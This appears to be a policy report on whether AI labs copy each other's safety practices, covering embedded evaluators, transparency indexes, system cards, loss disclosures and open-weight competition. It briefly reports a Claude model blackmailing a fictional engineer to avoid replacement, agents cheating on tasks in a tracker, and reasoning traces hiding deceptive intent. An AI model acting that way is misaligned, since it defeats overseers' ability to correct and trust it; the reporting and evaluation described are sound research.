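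The table compares three of these arrangements with OpenAI's terms from a year earlier. The details of OpenAI's pilot come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Outside testers at OpenAI, 2025 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
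|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly checkpoints before release | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, and selected tests and records |
| Duration | Usually around a model's launch | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | Offered to all, declined by some | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
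| Right to publish | Only with OpenAI's approval | Yes, without a veto | Yes, two reports | Yes, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Part of OpenAI's review | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it, but its board's safety committee gets the full report |
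| Who can end it | Unclear | Anthropic, according to critics | Unclear, but it lapses after four months | Unclear, but it lapses after six weeks |

Both companies gave up a good deal of control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic had also been strict until recently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, because METR had agreed to write it under older terms. Anthropic made no redactions. In an earlier exercise, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could withdraw at any time for any reason.

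### OpenAI's pilot and Altman's promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

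NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

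These limits matter because an evaluator who knows only what is in the approved documents can't ask about anything else. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system had been down for a week. Under the rules at OpenAI, Apollo could publish that only after finding its own evidence or getting OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. This gives some protection against a cover-up, but readers would learn much less than they would from the finding itself.

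OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing its safety claims. Companies also have ordinary reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators may overhear trade secrets, that a court may force them to hand over what they know, and that the staff who support them have other work to do. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for example by barring evaluators from joining a competitor for some time afterwards.

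The lack of standards is a reasonable excuse for starting small, but Anthropic had none either. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and praises OpenAI's choice of organisations, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September promise. His suspicion that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker commitment seems justified so far, although Transluce says both sides intend a broader assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027.

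Goodfire's role raises a different doubt because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, which is why Mowshowitz compares the work to ordinary contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### The limits of Anthropic's arrangement

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had no veto over this finding, and a company that cared only about its reputation would not have wanted it published.

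The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Competition was supposed to spread this kind of evaluation, but it also limits how much the public can learn from it.

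METR's independence therefore matters a great deal. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at will.

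The last objection is the most serious because it would apply to any evaluator, however independent. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. The public would notice, and Anthropic would look very bad for doing so just after publishing an essay on the importance of evaluators. The same risk to reputation keeps companies to their voluntary safety frameworks, and it has the same weaknesses here. METR's unfavourable finding in November suggests that fear of losing access has not silenced it so far.

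Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic worry that applies to both companies. She doubts that anyone can yet "verify" or "audit" safety in the usual sense, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Embedded evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting rules that define profit, so they mostly have to rely on judgement. If Cotra is right, publishing the evidence matters more than publishing a verdict, and Anthropic's redactions are a bigger problem than they first seem.

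### Why OpenAI followed

OpenAI acted after Anthropic at every stage. METR worked inside Anthropic in March and inside OpenAI in the summer, Altman's promise followed Amodei's, and OpenAI announced its agreements 32 days after Anthropic did. In 2023 OpenAI had taken three months to follow Anthropic with a safety framework, which was much easier to produce. Amodei's theory predicts a faster response, even on a more burdensome practice, to a company that has risen to the top of the industry. But alarm about AI was also far greater in September 2026 than in 2023, so the speed supports the theory only modestly.

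Altman's same-day promise is hard to interpret, because a company cannot work out in a day how to give outsiders access to its most sensitive systems. Either OpenAI had already been planning something similar, in which case Amodei affected little more than the timing, or Altman made the promise before his staff had worked out what it would require. The narrower terms of November fit the second explanation better.

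Altman's promise of "employee-like access" repeated the most distinctive words of Amodei's pledge, and he very probably took them from it, but OpenAI has not delivered that access. METR at Anthropic, and Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI, do have the right to tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. This idea may well have come from the evaluators themselves. Apollo treats the right as essential to its pilot. Transluce will report its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which had endorsed embedded assessments and proposed minimum conditions for them. As with safety frameworks, Anthropic was the first company to adopt an idea that METR and others had been developing.

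OpenAI is giving up staff time, computing power and some secrecy, but it withheld the access that would probably have been most uncomfortable, including open conversations with employees, internal messages and the right to publish results on unreleased models. The episode therefore only partly passes the check on how much the company gave up.

The summer's incidents are the strongest rival explanation. They brought METR and Redwood into OpenAI before either chief executive had made a pledge, and they helped persuade Amodei to make his. They are probably the main reason this happened in 2026. The accord explains much less. It came 17 days after Altman's promise, so it can't have caused that promise, and its language about hacking suggests that the same incidents prompted both. Its main effect on OpenAI may have been to give the company a lower standard it could claim to have met. Illinois's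 requirement for annual outside audits gave large developers another reason to start working with evaluators, but it doesn't require them to let evaluators work as if they were employees.

Without Amodei's pledge, OpenAI would probably still have let some evaluators in by the end of 2026, on narrow terms and after particular incidents. The pledge most likely made the programme earlier and broader. It also led Altman to publicly promise more than his company was ready to give, and critics have since judged OpenAI's pilot against that promise and Anthropic's terms. The race to the top depends on such comparisons. It should become clearer whether they can move OpenAI any further when the broader assessment with Transluce is due in early 2027. If the alarm of September has faded by then and OpenAI still widens access, that will be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than anything OpenAI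 did in 2026.

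## Transparency among AI companies as measured by audits and scorecards

An evaluator inside OpenAI can tell the public about that company, but finding out whether openness spreads from one company to another requires asking them all the same questions, preferably more than once. Several groups have tried this since 2023.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to guard model weights against theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

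The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Anthropic finished near the top but did not lead.

Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Several of the 11, including Meta, IBM and Nvidia, release the weights of their flagship models, so they have little to protect from theft. Others barely develop models of their own. The remaining five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, have the most to protect. All five disclosed something, and they averaged 53%, but none met all three indicators.

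A company earned a point on this scale by publishing a statement that satisfied the scorers, whether or not it did what the statement described. A zero doesn't mean that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and the company could have kept the other seven in private.

Wang and colleagues also often gave companies points for marking or detecting AI-generated sound and images when those companies make neither. Four of the 30 indicators cover these measures, and together they are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their decisions, partly because companies' promises were vague and nobody had defined what it means to "protect children" or to "empower" a safety team.

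A single audit can't show whether disclosure spread, but the scores are suggestive. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The first seven companies to sign the commitments averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 43%. Regular contact may have made the members more alike. But they are also large companies that build the kind of model the commitments were about, and Wang and colleagues prefer an explanation closer to this one.

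### Three editions of a transparency index

Repeated scorecards are better suited to showing change. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, each with 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics including training data, energy use, risk tests and how people use a model. The first, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), scored ten developers. The second followed in May 2024, and the third is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025).

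| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the method changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include information the companies had never disclosed. Even so, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company returning from the first edition disclosed something new. Some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, tripled its score, with about half of its points coming from new disclosures.

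This is the best evidence that a scorecard changed what AI companies disclose. The new information appeared in documents that the companies wrote for the index, so there is little doubt that the index prompted the disclosures. It is less clear whether a wish to beat rivals was a major motive. The researchers also asked specific questions, showed companies their draft scores and spent months talking to company staff, so companies might have answered even without being ranked.

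Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 drop in scores as a deterioration, and for some companies it clearly was. Meta's score halved, and that of the French developer Mistral fell by more than two-thirds. AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but did not in 2025.

But the average fell mostly because different companies were scored. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged 63, while the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points overall. The indicators also changed. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. A company that disclosed as much as the year before could easily have lost 6 points.

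The fall in participation is harder to dismiss. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached submitted a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One that refused said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Anthropic submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled one from public documents. Anthropic still outscored every other frontier developer, but a safety-focused company that wants openness to spread would normally be expected to submit its own report.

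The index shows little sign of a race to the top. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a humiliating score but gain nothing from a very good one. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but other companies have not visibly followed its example. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask suppliers more questions than consumers do. The three also have fewer secrets to protect because none of them builds frontier models.

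Many of the indicators have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the total is a poor guide to openness about safety. The scores for disclosing risks are more relevant. In 2023, OpenAI and Meta each earned 57% of the available points in that category, while Anthropic and Google each earned 29%. In 2025, when the questions were different, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI at 60%, and Meta had fallen to 20%, the same as Google.

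The index did improve transparency on one safety topic, the protection of model weights. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies now describe how they protect their weights, and credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. This result is only loosely comparable with the White House audit because the companies and criteria differ. Companies had often said that such disclosures would help thieves, but several were able to describe their security in general terms when asked.

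### Letter grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on safety more broadly. Its president, Max Tegmark, told *IEEE Spectrum* that the purpose of the first edition was not to shame anybody. In its summary of the newest edition, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

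| Edition | Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C | D+ | D+ | F | D− |
| July 2025 | 7 | C+ | C | C− | D | D |
| December 2025 | 8 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| July 2026 | 9 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

In the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

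Every company in the table improved between the first and second editions. Reputational pressure could explain this, but so could the institute's changes to the indicators and the panel, or the fact that companies were by then publishing the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Recent changes are mostly small. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff, and two of the 37 indicators were new, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

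The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the results. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own agenda. Companies do better if they answer its survey or endorse a 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. The index also relies on SaferAI's criteria and evidence for safety frameworks, so it does not independently confirm SaferAI's scores.

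Meta is the most plausible example of a company that responded to a bad grade. It received a failing grade in 2024 but had risen to fourth place by July 2026, with a more detailed framework and rewards for people who report flaws related to catastrophic risk. But Meta also faced legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, and its grades had stayed low for a year and a half before the recent improvement. No evidence in the record links any particular change at Meta to the index.

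xAI is a clearer case of a company that ignored its grades. It fell from fourth place to seventh, and in 2026 it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer either. In the previous edition, the institute had presented participation as a success. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies had taken part in the survey, and called this a win for transparency. Five took part in 2026 as well, out of nine companies instead of eight.

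Even the companies that care about their grades retreated from the promise that would cost them the most to keep. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic still ranked first, with the same C+ as before. A company with a comfortable lead can weaken its commitments considerably without losing its place, particularly when its rivals are weakening the same ones.

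### System cards

In 2018, researchers mostly from Google proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails. OpenAI published a much longer system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, which included the results of tests by outsiders. Anthropic published its first comparable document with Claude 2 that July. OpenAI established this practice among frontier developers and Anthropic followed, although people often associate it with Anthropic.

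By 2025 people expected a card with every major model, and noticed when one was missing.

| Model | Released | Card published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

Google explained its missing card by calling the March release experimental, although anybody could use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a card because it was not a frontier model. These excuses are evidence that a norm existed, since a company doesn't explain why it skipped something that nobody expected. They also show how easily a company can get around a norm that it defines for itself. If the duty begins with a "full" release or a "frontier" model, the company can postpone it by labeling the release or the model differently.

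Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, a competitor, for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and in August 2025 some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google later published a model card the day it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, and xAI published cards for its next two models. OpenAI launched a web page of safety test results for its models a month after the complaints about GPT-4.1.

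xAI passes the first two checks for influence, because it acted after its rivals and produced the same kind of document. It had other reasons to do so, however. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, less than three weeks before the Grok 4 card appeared, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code. Google's case is somewhat better evidence for the norm, because it had been publishing cards all along and the complaint was specifically about lateness.

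DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a technical paper that said very little about safety. The revised version that *Nature* published that September, after peer review, included safety tests. DeepSeek wanted the paper published and the journal could refuse, so the referees had more leverage over DeepSeek than any rival had.

Publishing a thorough system card can hurt a company. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test where it faced replacement. The finding was useful to other researchers, but it also led to weeks of headlines about blackmail by Claude. A developer that had never run the test got no such headlines, so system cards don't solve the problem of developers that don't test their models. Wan and colleagues found that only 4 of the 13 companies they scored had tested a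 model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

The norm gained legal force in January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card with this information is enough. A company that publishes its card on time may now be doing so only to obey the law, so timely publication is weak evidence that its peers influenced it. The content of the cards still varies. The Future of Life Institute complained in July 2026 that xAI had published no data on whether its models can automate AI research.

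### Anthropic follows OpenAI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well 13 of the company's models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. No leading developer had shared such figures in as much detail before.

Before training a language model to be an assistant, its developer trains it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The developer then tests the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's results, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these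 are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Outsiders learned a lot from these small differences. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Competitors could do the same calculation, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures would give them a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

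Anthropic answered 12 days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In it, chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" and published the company's own loss curve. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and noted that developers rarely share this kind of data.

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but had three objections to using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates the first objection with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same because their loss was roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much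 of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Companies are also hard to compare in practice. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. Competitors can't test their models on that code because they don't have it. The two published curves show how fast each company is improving, but not which one is ahead.

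By the four checks, this is a stronger case of influence than most of those cited for Anthropic, but here Anthropic was the follower. It acted within two weeks, published the same unusual kind of data, gave away information that rivals could use, and named the company it was responding to. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!" The comparison was probably unwelcome at Anthropic, which regards openness about risk as its speciality.

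Amodei still deserves part of the credit. Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he wrote about shared safety measures, so Anthropic had helped start the discussion, although OpenAI then moved first. Both companies' positions were partly self-interested. OpenAI chose a measure on which it was improving very quickly, and Anthropic's objections would spare Anthropic from a limit designed by OpenAI. But in less than two weeks, both companies published data they had previously kept secret.

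### Testing how models behave

The scorecards so far depend largely on what companies choose to write. Anyone with access to a released model can also test how it behaves, and the company has much less control over the results. In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a security start-up, began publishing the results of such tests in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated on their tasks.

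| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

xAI does badly here, as it does on paper. At the top, though, the order changes. Anthropic has the best grade in every edition of the AI Safety Index, yet its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. Google's two models are so far apart that a single grade for the company would hide most of what a customer needs to know.

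A cheating rate is closer to what customers care about than a count of policies. An agent that fakes its results wastes their money, so a developer with a bad rate has a commercial reason to improve it. The tracker does less to address risks that are less visible to customers, because an agent that never cheats on a coding task might still help someone make a weapon. Gray Swan can test only the models it can access, which excludes those that companies use only internally. Developers may also train their models to do well on these 25 scenarios without reducing cheating elsewhere, and the tracker is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

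## What open-weight and publicly funded models have made leading companies change

Unlike scorecards, open-weight models put pressure on the leading companies because they can take customers away. The best documented example began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

### DeepSeek's R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, four months earlier. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and code. R1 differed from o1 in three ways that mattered to OpenAI.

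R1 was far cheaper than OpenAI's o1, at $2.19 per million tokens of output compared with $60, according to VentureBeat. Users could also read R1's full reasoning, while OpenAI showed only a brief overview, partly to stop rivals from using the reasoning, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek also published its training method, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. This method uses few examples written by people. DeepSeek let anyone use the weights and train other models on R1's output.

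Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. OpenAI then took four steps that people have linked to R1.

| OpenAI's step | Days after R1 | Features shared with R1 | What OpenAI gave up | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave free users a reasoning model, o3-mini | 11 | Free access | Some computing power and revenue | OpenAI had planned the model since 2024 |
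| Altman's remark about openness | 11 | None | Nothing | A direct question from the public |
| Showed more of o3-mini's reasoning | 17 | Partly visible reasoning | Some secrecy | Google and Alibaba already showed theirs |
| Released gpt-oss | 197 | Free weights, permissive licence, full reasoning | Little, since its best models stayed closed | Other open-weight rivals, and customers who wanted to run models themselves |

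### Price and visible reasoning

OpenAI had shown o3-mini in December and promised it for the end of January, so R1 did not cause the launch, but it may have influenced the generous terms. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free users would get o3-mini. OpenAI also raised the daily message limit for many paying users from 50 to 150. Developers paid $4.40 per million output tokens, which was 63% less than the launch price of the previous small model but still twice the price of R1.

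In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its larger o3 model by 80%. DeepSeek probably made prices fall sooner, but nobody can say by how much, because Google was also selling a strong, cheap reasoning model by then and the price of any given level of ability had been falling for years. Pressure from open-weight models has continued. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on one index, at 60% of the price.

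The change to visible reasoning is better evidence of influence. OpenAI launched o3-mini with its reasoning hidden, then reversed that decision within a week. *Reasoning in High Gear* points out that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ also let users see their reasoning. Both had been available for at least a month before R1, and OpenAI had not responded to either. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, reported that the change came in the wake of R1. OpenAI gave a different reason in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, saying that users had found the answers easier to trust when they could see the reasoning. Both explanations can be true, since millions of those users had just tried R1.

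OpenAI copied only part of the practice. It showed users a tidied version of the reasoning but kept the raw text, which would have been most useful to competitors, hidden. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described the tidied version as "a big step closer" to the original in a post that Mezha (2025) reproduced.

Whether full copying would have been good for safety is debatable. A model's reasoning can reveal that it plans to cheat or deceive, so outside researchers benefit from reading it. But when OpenAI released o1, it argued that a company that shows customers raw reasoning will be tempted to train that reasoning to look presentable, which might teach the model to leave out its worst intentions. This argument also served OpenAI's commercial interests, as the company acknowledged, but it has some merit.

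Companies also showed raw reasoning only briefly. Anthropic displayed it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but in May both Anthropic and Google switched to summaries for their new models. R1's third novelty was its published training method, and OpenAI never released a comparable account of how it trained o1 or o3.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

When asked on Reddit on 31 January 2025 about releasing model weights, Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority (Willison, 2025). In the same session, he called R1 a very good model and said OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025).

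The remark committed OpenAI to nothing, but the company acted on it. At the end of March it announced an open-weight model, and on 5 August it released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was much more capable and stayed closed. Because gpt-oss was a good but second-tier product, its release does not show that competition can make a leading company give away its best model. DeepSeek was probably one of several reasons for the release. Meta and Alibaba had been winning over developers with free models for years, and the American government had begun to worry that the world would build on Chinese ones.

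This step also mattered most for safety. In July, Altman postponed the release for more tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI's researchers then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. Even after this training, it did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

These tests were more demanding than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests, and OpenAI would have had little reason to run them if it had kept the weights private. DeepSeek therefore deserves some indirect credit for a useful safety practice, though the practice addressed a risk created by releasing the weights. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and concluded that it might be slightly more capable in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.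 Developers can make that argument more easily for the next release if the open-weight models already available have weak safeguards.

DeepSeek may have had a more direct effect on security. OpenAI accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models, and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had since accelerated efforts to tighten internal security, letting fewer staff see sensitive projects. Stronger protection against theft is a safeguard because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its other protections. But OpenAI was defending itself against DeepSeek, not copying it, and the secrecy that protects weights also makes it harder for outsiders to examine a company.

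### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. R1 was 130 days behind when it was released.

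How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual gap at 6 to 18 months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so his three-month figure probably understates the gap in what developers can build.

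Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025.

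### What a careful company gains by waiting

Suppose Alder finishes a model in January that can break into ordinary company networks, and open-weight models are six months behind. If Alder withholds its model from the public, attackers will still have something similar by July. Withholding it protects people from this ability for about six months. After that it adds little protection, but Alder keeps losing sales until it releases the model. If the lag is three months, the protection lasts only about three months.

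Waiting might also lengthen the lag, because open-weight developers can train on a rival model's answers only once the model is public. Nobody has measured how much this matters.

The extra time is more useful when people can prepare quickly. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restraint was worthwhile, and finding a flaw is only the first step. An Epoch AI report, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.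 The problem is worse in biology, because developing a new vaccine or stockpiling masks usually takes longer than any of these lags.

Some commentators concluded that withholding models had become pointless. Uren (2026) argued this in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, before GLM-5.3 existed. The conclusion was premature because finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills. In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking real software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Baptista and Chen (2026) report that GLM-5.3 came closer, scoring 54% on this benchmark to Mythos 5's 78%, although the two were about level at finding flaws.

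A delay by a leading company therefore still protects the public, but only for months. This weakens the race to the top, largely regardless of how much influence the company's example has. Even if Anthropic persuaded every closed competitor to wait, the protection would last only until the best open-weight developer caught up, unless that developer waited too.

### Safeguards and safety documents

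In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, and gave early access to selected partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai's wording also echoed that of Anthropic's programme for Mythos.

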